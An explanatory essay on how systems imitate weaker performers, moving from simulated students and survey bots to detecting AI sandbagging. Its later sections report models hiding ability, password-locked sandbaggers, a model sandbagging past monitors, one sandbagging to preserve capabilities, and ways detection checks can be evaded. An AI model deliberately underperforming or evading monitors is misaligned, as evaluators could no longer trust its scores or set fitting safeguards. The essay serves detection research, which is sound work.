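An imitation of a less able person can fail by performing too well. A chess engine has to miss good moves to pass as a club player, and a language model posing as a ten-year-old has to get some sums wrong. The baseline in these cases is the person's weaker performance, which a convincing imitation has to reproduce in detail.

A model can easily match a less able student's test score, but it also has to make the same mistakes. For example, a child who has not learned to borrow when subtracting, and who always takes the smaller digit from the larger, thinks 82 − 25 is 63. A model imitating this child has to answer 63, and not 61 or 70, but get 87 − 25 right, because that needs no borrowing. It also has to keep making the same mistake until somebody explains borrowing. In *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, Yuan,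 Xiao and colleagues (2026) similarly ask anyone who builds a simulated student to specify what the student knows, how the errors are structured, and whether and how teaching changes them.

Failing the wrong questions can give an imitation away quickly. In the Rasch model, which test designers have used since 1960, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the student's ability θ and the question's difficulty b:

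P(correct) = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b)).

Suppose an average student (θ = 0) takes a test with ten easy questions (b = −2) and ten hard ones (b = 2). The student has an 88% chance of getting each easy question right and a 12% chance on each hard one, so they get about nine easy questions and one hard question right. An impostor who answers half of all the questions wrong at random also scores about ten out of twenty, but gets about five of each kind right. On average, the impostor's twenty answers give evidence of more than 5,000 to 1 that they did not come from an average student.

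### Learning mistakes and acting them

Chess models such as Maia learned their mistakes from real players at each rating, whereas a general-purpose assistant is usually just told to behave like a weaker person and perhaps given some examples.

*StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 30 Lichess players. GPT-5.4, given each player's profile and recent history, correctly predicted 23.2% of their moves. Maia-2, given only the players' ratings, predicted 45.4%. The researchers also trained a small language model on many players' records and then on each player's own. It predicted 51.5%.

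GPT-5.4 may have scored low more because it was playing a role than because general models lack information about how weak players play chess. In Monroe and colleagues' comparison, which used different positions, the much older GPT-3.5 matched more than half of the moves, probably because it was continuing game records rather than playing a role.

The advantage of training was smaller outside chess. For 15 people learning English, Yang and colleagues measured how well simulated essays matched each learner's rate and types of error, on a scale from 0 to 1. The trained models scored 0.56 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.51, no better than the small model before training. For 15 mathematics students, the trained models picked the same multiple-choice option as the student 64% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-5.4 and 51% for GPT-4o. A simulator can do well on this measure by answering correctly if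 the students usually do too, so the gap between the trained models and GPT-5.4 could be larger than three points on the questions the students got wrong.

*Multimodal Item Parameter Estimation using Simulated Response Probabilities* (2026) presents a model that is probably the closest thing to Maia for school exams. The model is trained to reproduce how often students at each level of ability choose each answer, including the wrong ones. The paper reports that the model's probabilities give accurate estimates of how hard new questions are.

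### Matching the scores of a school year

Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, gave 11 models 489 multiple-choice questions from the main national test of American schoolchildren. The questions were for grades 4, 8 and 12, roughly ages 9, 13 and 17. Each model answered once normally and again after an instruction to act as an average student in that grade. The researchers used the Rasch model to convert the results into percentiles, so a perfect imitation of the average student would be at 50. These are three of the models' mathematics results, before and after the instruction:

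| Model | Grade 4 | Grade 8 | Grade 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 98.9 → 98.3 | 98.5 → 99.5 | 95.1 → 99.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 89.0 → 44.7 | 70.8 → 11.7 | 79.5 → 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6 → 18.5 | 99.3 → 22.5 | 96.1 → 30.3 |

The strongest of the three models hardly changed, and the other two sometimes became far too weak. In fourth-grade reading, Qwen2.5-7B fell from the 98th percentile to the 5th, about where random guessing would put it. Across all 11 models, the instruction helped on average in both subjects and every grade, but the models still ended up 15 to 31 percentile points from the middle. No combination of model and instruction worked throughout. Two models trained on teaching material did no better, presumably because good teaching material shows how to get things right.

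All these models date from 2025 or earlier, but later work found similar problems. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) describes a study of more than 20 models in which the most capable were especially bad at suppressing their knowledge. It also describes a workaround, which is to use weaker models to stand in for weaker students. Researchers tried this in 2024 on questions about databases, but the estimated difficulties had a correlation of only 0.35 with those from real students, which suggests that different questions are hard for weak models and weak students.

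Large groups of simulated students can imitate real students better than individual simulations can. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) simulated classes of up to 300 students at four levels, and the share who answered a question correctly correlated with the share of real students who did. The correlation varied a lot between models and grades, but larger classes and averaging several models improved it. The researchers suspect that models that are good at mathematics may be worse at imitating students who struggle with it.

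Simulated test-takers also vary less than people do, according to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026). The paper explains that this makes estimates of difficulty unreliable, especially for easy questions that nearly all the simulated test-takers answer correctly. It also cites a case in which ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty of a Brazilian national exam's 1,031 questions.

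### Making the right mistakes

Language models can predict to some extent which wrong answers tempt people, but they are much worse at predicting which people will choose them. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) tested 42 models on reading questions. How often the models favoured each wrong answer had a correlation of 0.32 with how often people chose it. The correlation was only 0.09 for how strongly each wrong answer separated weaker readers from stronger ones. Imitating people at a particular level requires knowing which mistakes they tend to make, and Maia learns this from the ratings attached to its games.

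A model can go wrong in more ways when it imitates a student in conversation. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used about 1,900 online chats in which human tutors helped middle-school students with mathematics. At each turn, a model wrote what the student might say next, and the researchers compared this with what the student actually said. When the real student made an error, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini made the same one 1% to 3% of the time. Smaller models that the researchers had trained on the chats did so 5% to 8% of the time.

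Even a perfect simulator would score well below 100% here, since a student who repeated the conversation might make different errors. But the models could have done better, since GPT-4.1 reproduced 19% of the errors when it was given a summary of the student's behaviour in that same conversation.

The assistants in the same study looked slightly better than the trained models at predicting whether the student would be right or wrong, mostly because they answered correctly nearly all the time and most of the students' answers were correct. They also wrote too much and too neatly. Real students averaged about four words per turn, while one version of GPT-4.1 averaged eleven. The trained models sounded much more like students, but they averaged only two words per turn and rarely made typing errors.

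Language models can already imitate single mistakes convincingly. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, Keramati, Cao and Mohammadi (2026) had several models write programs with the kinds of logical error that students make. Experts compared simulated and real errors in a sample of 401 without knowing which were which, and the researchers concluded that the two were functionally indistinguishable. The simulated errors became less like students' on problems that real students found harder. The experts judged whether errors were plausible, and producing a plausible error is easier than predicting the error a particular student would make.

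### Staying wrong

A real misconception survives some conversation. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested whether simulated ones do. Seven models each played a student who had just given a wrong answer, and then received one of three kinds of feedback. It addressed the misconception behind the answer, addressed a different misconception, or only mentioned that the answer was wrong. If F is the share of cases in which the model switched to the correct answer, the score is

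F(right misconception) − ½ × [F(wrong misconception) + F(no explanation)].

A student who switches answers only after hearing the relevant explanation scores 1, and one who switches regardless of the feedback scores 0. On arithmetic questions, the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, switched 96%, 94% and 93% of the time, depending on the feedback, for a score of about 0.02. No model scored above 0.14. The models that were best at finding the correct answer unaided had the lowest scores, apparently because any hint of an error led them to solve the problem again.

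The test was harsh in that the instructions gave the models the student's wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, so the models had to infer it. In a follow-up, the models explained their wrong answer before receiving feedback. Several of the stronger ones gave explanations that fitted the misconception well but still abandoned it after the feedback.

Training helped a good deal. Do and colleagues trained two small models on examples of selective behaviour, and one model's score rose by 0.55 on arithmetic and by 0.25 on a second set of questions. However, another language model wrote the examples, and the score rewards behaving like an ideal student. Real children sometimes change a correct answer because a teacher frowned. The study included no real students, so it can't show how often they switch after irrelevant feedback.

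*StudentSim* has the opposite weakness. It counts a simulated chess player as responsive if the player finds the correct move after reading advice that leads towards it. The trained models did this 91% of the time, GPT-5.4 72% and Maia-2, which cannot read advice, 27%. But the correct move came from an engine, and there is no record of what the real players would have done after the same advice. The simulated weak players may therefore be learning from advice better than real ones would.

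*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026), the newest study of simulated students, looks directly for this kind of slip. It examines 130 practice lessons in which teachers taught a simulated child and the child departed at least once from what it was supposed to know. The most common departure was knowing too much. In lessons on subtraction with borrowing, 67% of the departures involved knowledge or methods the child should not have had, and another 12% involved the child noticing or outgrowing its own misconception.

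The researchers then replayed such moments with five model configurations. GPT-5.3-chat, which had produced the original slips, slipped again in 62% of the subtraction cases when it saw only the teacher's question, and in 70% to 90% when it also saw the earlier conversation. In cases from a science lesson, it slipped again 22% of the time with the question alone and 33% to 47% of the time with the conversation. These rates don't measure how often a simulated child slips in an ordinary lesson, because the researchers replayed only cases where GPT-5.3-chat had already slipped. This selection also made that model look worse than the others.

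More capable models generally slipped less. This is encouraging for anyone who wants realistic simulated students, but it seems to contradict Do and colleagues. One possible reason is that these models had a full description of what the child believed, and more capable models follow detailed instructions better. Extra reasoning did not reliably help. When the earlier conversation was included, GPT-5.5 slipped more often with long reasoning than with none.

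### Remembering too much

Researchers who run experiments online have started to use this difficulty as a test. *Are they human?* (Schug and Lake, 2026) uses serial recall, a standard memory task in which people see a list and repeat it in order. Most adults can recall about seven digits. They typically remember the beginning and end of the list better than the middle, and they often swap neighbouring items.

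Schug and Lake compared online participants with language models, including some explicitly told to imitate the limits of human memory. They fitted a cognitive model, a mathematical description of how people's memory works, to the answers and could still distinguish the two groups. An instruction to forget can lower a score without producing the human pattern of forgetting, just as the impostor in the Rasch example matched the expected total but answered the wrong questions correctly.

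This result covers models that were asked to imitate people, and a model trained on human recall might do better. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) also finds that models remember more than people even when asked to imitate them, but reports that other methods made their forgetting more like people's. The test can also flag people who didn't use AI, since a participant who writes the list down will look like a model.

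Other experiments suggest that the problem extends beyond memory. *CogArena* (2026) had AI agents take ten psychology experiments on the web, as human participants would, and found that agents could complete an experiment without showing the behaviour patterns people reliably show in it. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) compared 100 people with three leading agents on 30 tasks and found that how participants worked distinguished the groups better than their final answers did. Chess sites rely on thinking times and mouse movements for much the same reason. *Just Be Human* (2026) applies the idea to cognitive biases, people's systematic errors of judgement.

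### A survey respondent that passes the checks

Impostors usually have a much easier task in surveys. Many surveys include attention checks, simple questions that catch careless people and crude bots. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an automated respondent around o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, and gave it a different invented identity for each survey. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, Westwood reports in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (PNAS, 2025).

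A pass rate that high makes the checks useless for finding such a machine. If attentive people pass a check 95% of the time, an invented but plausible figure, then passing is very slight evidence that a respondent is a machine, and failing favours a person by about 25 to 1.

The respondent also generally avoided showing abilities that people lack, and it adjusted the knowledge it showed to fit its invented identity. Asked for the capitals of the 50 American states, it got 95.5% right as someone with a postgraduate degree and 30.0% as someone who had not finished high school. It gave the correct capital of its own supposed state 90.7% of the time. Accuracy rose plausibly with education, but the overall figure was 74.8%, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for ordinary respondents and a possible way to spot such a machine. Westwood judged the answers by whether they would get past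 existing quality checks, which is a lower standard than matching the answers of real people with the same background.

The survey researchers Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and two later papers overstate the danger and conflate different risks. PNAS rejected their reply in May 2026, and they published it themselves. One of the researchers works for Prolific, which recruits people for online studies, and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a study that found chatbots were not yet getting into the data. Several of that study's researchers also had ties to Prolific. Natalia Pinzón, a researcher at the University of California, Davis, who was not involved in the study, called it rigorous but saw a broader problem in organised fraud by people, some of whom use language models.

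The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* similarly describes a global trade in fake survey responses, in which what looks like a bot is often a person abroad who speaks little English and wants the payment. Westwood's own paper cites an estimate that 31% of raw survey responses are fraudulent, but doesn't attribute them to AI in particular.

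Westwood showed that a machine can pass as a respondent. The critics are mostly addressing a different question, arguing that few machines are doing so yet. They may be right for now, but such counts can miss machines that are good enough to pass, just as they can miss chess cheats who use Maia.

### Simulated students in classrooms and in tests of AI

Trainee teachers can practise on a realistic simulation of a weak student without harming a real child's education. The practice is only worthwhile if the simulated student stays confused until the explanation is good enough. If it suddenly remembers how to borrow in subtraction, it rewards bad teaching. Exam boards could also use simulated students to estimate how hard new questions are before any real student sees them, although current simulations are too unreliable to replace trials with real students.

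Developers can also use simulated students to train AI tutors, which need far more practice than real students could provide. Yang and colleagues trained a chess tutor by rewarding advice that led a simulated student to better moves. Competitive players rated advice from this tutor and two others without knowing which tutor had written it. They found no misleading errors in 90.5% of responses from Yang's tutor, compared with 71.6% for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student and 75.7% for a tutor without this training. They also rated its teaching slightly higher, at 3.3 out of 5, compared with 3.1 and 3.0 for the other two.

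The winning tutor's training also penalised advice that misdescribed the board and rewarded the intended teaching style. The other tutors' training did neither, so these differences, rather than the simulated student, could explain much of the gain in accuracy. The study did not measure whether any real player learned more.

A model that can predict a weak student's wrong answers could also give those answers when it is being tested itself, to hide its ability. The slips that spoil simulated students might help testers detect this, particularly in conversation, where they were more common than in single questions. But developers of educational software have good reasons to train models not to make these slips.

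## Testing whether a model is hiding its ability

AI developers test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon, and use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. If a model can do more than its score suggests, the safeguards may be too weak. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for any model that conceals its true capabilities. The paper notes that developers could cause this by accident, for example with training that hides dangerous knowledge instead of removing it.

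Suppose a model answers 40% of the questions on a biology test correctly. It may not know the other answers, or it may have refused some questions, which testers can usually see from its replies. The testers may also have done a poor job of elicitation (bringing out a model's best performance), perhaps by giving unclear instructions or too little time. A sandbagging model knows more of the answers but deliberately gives wrong ones. Clearer instructions or a little extra training can raise a sandbagging model's score, but they can also raise the score of an honest model after poor elicitation, so a higher score does not prove that the model was hiding anything.

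Researchers have shown that people can make language models underperform on chosen tests while they perform normally on others.

### Finding a baseline

A chess investigator can look up millions of games by rated players, but testers have no reliable record of a new model's full ability, because any earlier result might also be too low. According to *Propensities Please* (2026), sandbagging is harder to detect than some other misbehaviour partly because testers have to judge it against an ability they may not know.

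Human exam results are one possible baseline, but they can make a model look suspicious when it isn't hiding anything. Models and people find different questions hard, as the attempt to use weak models in place of weak students suggested. A model can easily fail questions that most schoolchildren can answer, and solve ones that graduates get wrong, without hiding any ability.

Weaker models are probably a better comparison, because they learn in much the same way as the model being tested, but their abilities are uneven too. Taylor and colleagues found that the small model Llama-3.1-8B won or drew 97% of its tic-tac-toe games against a perfect opponent, more than some much larger models. A tester who expected larger models to do better at everything would have wrongly suspected those models of sandbagging.

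Testers can also compare a model with its earlier versions. If a new version improves at everything except one dangerous skill, they have a good reason to investigate. This doesn't help if the earlier versions were sandbagging too, or if the skill is so new that there is no trend.

The remaining option is to compare the model with itself after further training. If its score rises a lot after too little training to teach the skill, the model probably had the skill already. But testers still need to know how much a model that isn't hiding its ability would improve after the same training.

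### Tests for feigned impairment

Psychologists have a similar problem with people who may be faking memory loss or poor eyesight. In a forced-choice test, the person must pick one of two answers to every question, guessing if they don't know. Someone who remembers nothing should get about half right, so the test has a baseline that does not depend on anyone's past performance.

Suppose a person gets 35 out of 100 two-choice questions right. Someone who guessed every answer would do this badly only about once in 570 tests, so the result suggests that the person knew many of the answers and avoided them. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because even someone who had a 35% chance of getting each question right would be only about 97 times as likely as a guesser to get exactly 35 right.

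*Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a theft suspect who claimed to have an intellectual disability. Tsuji repeatedly showed him two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more. He chose the wrong set every time in more than ten trials. Someone guessing would get ten wrong in a row about once in 1,000 attempts.

A person can hide a lot of knowledge without scoring below chance. If someone knows a share k of the answers, deliberately gets a share w of those wrong, and guesses the rest, their expected score on two-option questions is

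k(1 − w) + (1 − k)/2.

A forced-choice test detects hidden ability when a model scores below chance. With two options, a model's expected score is below chance only if it deliberately answers wrong on more than half of the questions it knows. With four options, the share has to be more than three quarters. A model that could score 90% on a four-option test can therefore lower its score to 50% by deliberately missing about 46% of the questions it knows, and this would not be detected because 50% is still above the 25% expected from guessing.

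Many people who fake an impairment seem to understand this. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that about 40% of them mostly choose wrong answers, while 45% to 50% mix right and wrong answers to look as if they are guessing. In laboratory studies, forced-choice tests catch 40% to 60% of fakers and clear about 95% of genuine cases.

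People are bad at imitating chance, though. They switch between right and wrong answers about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who is guessing. Over 100 questions, that difference is about two standard deviations. Orthey and colleagues tried to use this difference to catch students who were faking red-green colour blindness by mixing right and wrong answers. Counting switches gave an AUROC of 0.69 on the standard test, but did no better than chance when some colours were fainter than others. The check may be even less useful for AI, because a computer program can generate truly random choices.

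Some memory tests instead use tasks that look harder than they are. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* describes one that shows people 50 drawings and then asks which of two drawings they saw. Guessing would give a score of about 25, but examiners become suspicious of any score below about 45, because people with real memory problems usually do better than fakers expect. Testers could similarly give AI models questions that look hard but that even small models answer correctly. They would still need a baseline showing how small, honest models perform.

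### Do models score below chance?

*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tested the forced-choice idea on three small language models. Each model was told to underperform and answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects. The lowest of the twelve scores was 15.6%, above the 10% expected from guessing.

Two of the models mostly ignored the instruction to do worse. The third, Llama-3-8B, chose option E 32% of the time and option F 26% of the time, regardless of which option was right. After the instruction, its accuracy on physics questions whose answer was E rose by 33 percentage points. The other two models could avoid right answers when explicitly told to, and one of them got only 2.4% of economics questions right.

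The largest models may behave differently. In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to underperform on four-option questions. At their lowest, both got 1.2% right, compared with about 25% for random guessing. A model that did not know the answers could hardly avoid them so consistently.

Before drawing that conclusion, testers have to rule out other causes. A model that always picks A will score low if A is rarely the right answer, so testers should vary the order of the options. *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry* recommends checking for scores below chance in hearing tests, but notes that technical or procedural errors can also cause them. In an AI test, a mistake in the answer key could have the same effect.

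A preference for certain answer letters can be a sign of sandbagging. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) suggests that it might expose a model whose overall score looks plausible. Gan and colleagues lowered one model's score to match that of a naturally weaker model. The lowered model chose one letter 46% of the time, while the weaker model chose no letter more than 27% of the time. But they found that someone who knows about this check can remove most of the preference.

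### Failing easy questions and passing hard ones

Person-fit statistics can reveal an unlikely combination of right and wrong answers even when the total score is ordinary. Examiners use them to detect fraud in educational tests. The best-known one, l_z, is the number of standard deviations between the log-probability of the answers and its expected value. Fast-DetectGPT scores text in a similar way.

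The probabilities can come from the Rasch model. In the earlier example, an average student had an 88% chance on each of ten easy questions and a 12% chance on each of ten hard ones. A student who gets nine easy questions and one hard one right has an l_z of about 0.3. An impostor who gets five of each right has the same total, and therefore the same estimated ability, but an l_z of about −5.3.

*Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) explains that l_z is not an ordinary z-score when the person's ability is estimated from the same answers. Researchers can avoid the problem by finding out what l_z scores ordinary test-takers get.

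Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, did this with 171 language models on a test of whether models refuse harmful requests. They then told models to be as cautious as possible, either throughout the test or only on some questions. At a threshold that flagged 10% of ordinary models, l_z flagged 90% of runs where a model changed its behaviour only on its weakest category of questions, and 97% of runs where it did so only after a trigger phrase. It flagged 35% of runs where the model was more cautious throughout, because a consistently cautious model has an ordinary pattern of answers.

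Comparing the model with its own earlier results on a 40-question test caught 84% of those consistent cases, but this requires that the model answered honestly the first time. The models in this experiment were also hiding their willingness to help with harmful requests, so the figures may not apply to tests of ability. If only one model in 100 were sandbagging, fewer than one in ten of the models that l_z flagged would actually be sandbagging.

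Person-fit may also be least reliable for models with low scores, which are the ones testers need to check. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) applied a similar statistic to medical questions and found that weak models were disproportionately likely to have unusual answer patterns. An honest weak model could therefore look like a strong one that is sandbagging.

Comparing the model with one particular weaker model can be more informative. At the same overall accuracy, Gan and colleagues' lowered model answered 41% of the hardest third of reasoning questions correctly, while the naturally weaker model answered 15%. If those rates were exact and the questions independent, about 43 hard questions would on average give 5,000-to-1 evidence that a model was the lowered one rather than the weaker one. But the comparison only works if the tester knows which weaker model to expect. When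 the models had to use software tools instead of choosing an answer, the lowered model closely matched the weaker one in the difficulty of the tasks it failed and the mistakes it made.

Two people also sorted the models' errors on reasoning questions by type, such as faulty calculation or misunderstanding the question, and found no difference between the lowered model and the weaker one.

A faithful imitation would pass all these tests. Suppose a model knows all twenty answers in the Rasch example, but answers each question correctly only as often as an average student would. Its total score and its l_z will vary exactly as an average student's do, and it will score below chance no more often. Even a likelihood-ratio test could not tell the two apart by which questions they got right. The model would also have to choose believable wrong answers. Assistants that play weak students often fail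 at this, but models can learn to imitate a real weaker test-taker much more closely.

### An auditing game with two sandbaggers

Taylor and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic tested how hard such an imitation would be to detect. One team prepared five models, and another had to work out which ones were sandbagging.

Two of the five models were hiding their ability. Cedar imitated a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, on a wide range of tasks, while Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises. Both performed normally if their input contained a secret password, so the organisers could confirm that the ability was there. The three honest models had features that might look suspicious. Baobab used too many double negatives, Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning, and Yew was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with extra layers that did nothing.

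The investigators had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them, then 80 more in which they could train them. They also had Llama-3.1-8B as an honest model for comparison. Their answer counted as correct if they put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for a sandbagger, or at 50% or less for an honest model.

| Model | Truth | Estimate without training | Estimate with training |
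|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The investigators were right about one of the five models at first and two at the end. After the first phase, they even said Cedar was the only model fit to release. The rules encouraged extreme estimates, so they were probably less certain than the table suggests.

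Many of the mistakes came from reading the models' replies. Nothing in Cedar's replies looked suspicious. An AI program used in the analysis flagged Baobab's accuracy of almost exactly 50% on science questions as possibly deliberate. The investigators suspected Yew partly because they expected it to outperform Llama-3.1-8B, but Yew was Llama-3.1-8B.

Changing the instructions was no more reliable for detecting sandbaggers. The investigators looked for models that improved surprisingly under new instructions, but honest models often improved as much as the sandbaggers. Even irrelevant text sometimes raised an honest model's score. Different models responded to different instructions, so the investigators could not reliably use Llama-3.1-8B to predict how an honest model would respond.

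Probes, which are simple programs that read a model's internal activity, did better. These probes looked for patterns that occur when a model makes dishonest statements. They gave high readings for Cedar on many tasks, but double negatives also triggered high readings, and the probes did not work on Oak. The investigators did not trust them enough to change their minds about Cedar. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) similarly notes that probes are more useful on some models than on others and carry over poorly from one kind of deception to another.

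Random changes to a model's internal numbers sometimes disrupt sandbagging and raise the model's score. When Taylor and colleagues tried this after the game, the best result averaged 9% above the model's usual score on tasks where it was sandbagging and 4% above on tasks where it was not. The difference was too small and inconsistent to identify a sandbagger.

The most effective method was to train each model on a single correct answer from the test. This restored Cedar's full performance, and the investigators correctly concluded that Cedar was hiding its ability. They ran out of time to try the method on Oak's hacking exercises, and they wrongly cleared Oak because training it on other tasks had not helped. The method later raised Oak's score on those exercises by about 35 percentage points.

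But the training also improved honest models. One of them, Baobab, gained 10 points on difficult science questions, so the investigators kept suspecting it. Oak's gain is also hard to interpret. The password raised its score by only 13 points, so the other 22 or so points of that gain probably came from something the training added.

Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend using training to remove possible sandbagging, even if testers can't tell whether there was any. Testers who want to find out what a model can do may not need to know why its first score was low. The training still requires good examples for the dangerous task itself, which may not exist for open-ended work such as research. A model might also perform well only when it detects that it is in training.

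In an easier trial game, the investigators caught one of two sandbaggers and suspected none of the honest models. One of the sandbaggers made obviously deliberate mistakes. Cedar was harder to catch because it had learned from a real weaker model's answers. The two games included only ten models, too few to estimate error rates. A model that has to reason about when to sandbag might be easier to catch than Cedar, because it could reveal its plan in its written reasoning. But it might also resist training better.

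### What changes inside a chess model

Maia-3 can play far below its full ability, and its rating input specifies the strength it should play at. This makes it convenient for studying internal signs of hidden skill. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) raised the rating input from 700 to 2500 in a 23-million-parameter version of Maia-3, without changing the network.

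The network has eight layers, each with 16 attention heads, which are parts that combine information from different squares. Litman removed the output of one head at a time and measured how much the network's raw score for a particular move changed. Averaging over all the heads showed how deep in the network most of the relevant computation happened.

Litman mainly studied forks, here moves that attack the king and queen at once. As the rating rose, the average depth of the computation increased by 0.52 to 0.88 layers, most for knight forks. One early head contributed about the same amount at every rating. Two later heads contributed four to eight times as much to knight forks at 2500 as at 700.

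This suggests that the network does less of the specialised work when it imitates a weak player. If so, a test that looks for a suppressed right answer inside the network might find nothing, because the network is not finding the best move and then choosing another. However, Litman measured only how much each head affected the move's score. The network might still detect the fork at a low rating, with little effect on that score.

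The depth of the model's work increased even for quiet moves and blunders, by 0.21 to 0.32 layers for blunders, so depth is also not a simple measure of skill. A tester who saw a shallow pattern would need to compare it with the same model at full strength before concluding that the model was hiding anything.

Testing is even harder with a sandbagging language model, which may not have a single skill setting like Maia-3's. Even if it did, nobody would tell the tester where to find it. Litman leaves open whether the result applies to other models, and cites a study of language models that found no tendency for harder problems to use deeper layers. The chess result is stronger evidence that one network can contain several levels of skill than that testers can find the highest one.

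### What developers reported in 2026

Developers now address sandbagging in system cards, documents that describe how they tested a new model and what they found. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 treats it as a separate research category and includes outside tests by the evaluation group Apollo Research. Anthropic's April card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on possible sandbagging in tests of dangerous abilities.

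The clearest evidence that a model can hide its ability comes from OpenAI's September safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, which reports that the model could sandbag without detection when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors. This does not show that the model sandbags on its own. The overview also reports that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there.

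In other experiments, researchers give a model a reason to sandbag and observe what it does. In 2025, Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reported that GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. Goals in the model's instructions strongly affected how deceptively it behaved. These results are closer to unprompted sandbagging, but the researchers still created the reason to sandbag.

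Forkast reports that in one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, GPT-5.6 was completely wrong about what the test measured in about 70% of the samples where it tried to game the test. Its strategies failed in those samples, but a model that understood the test better might have distorted the result more.

There is much less evidence of sandbagging in ordinary use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, reports that monitoring of the model's use inside the company found no sandbagging. The monitoring could detect some misbehaviour, since it found rare cases of the model working around safety controls to finish a task. But a model has less reason to hide its abilities in everyday work than in a test that might lead to restrictions. Anthropic also found that the model was unusually good at controlling its reasoning and completing secret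 side tasks, which the company considers weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that a lack of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. This is especially important for sandbagging, because if Astra can avoid detection when researchers ask it to sandbag, the fact that the same monitors haven't caught it sandbagging unasked is weak evidence that it never does.
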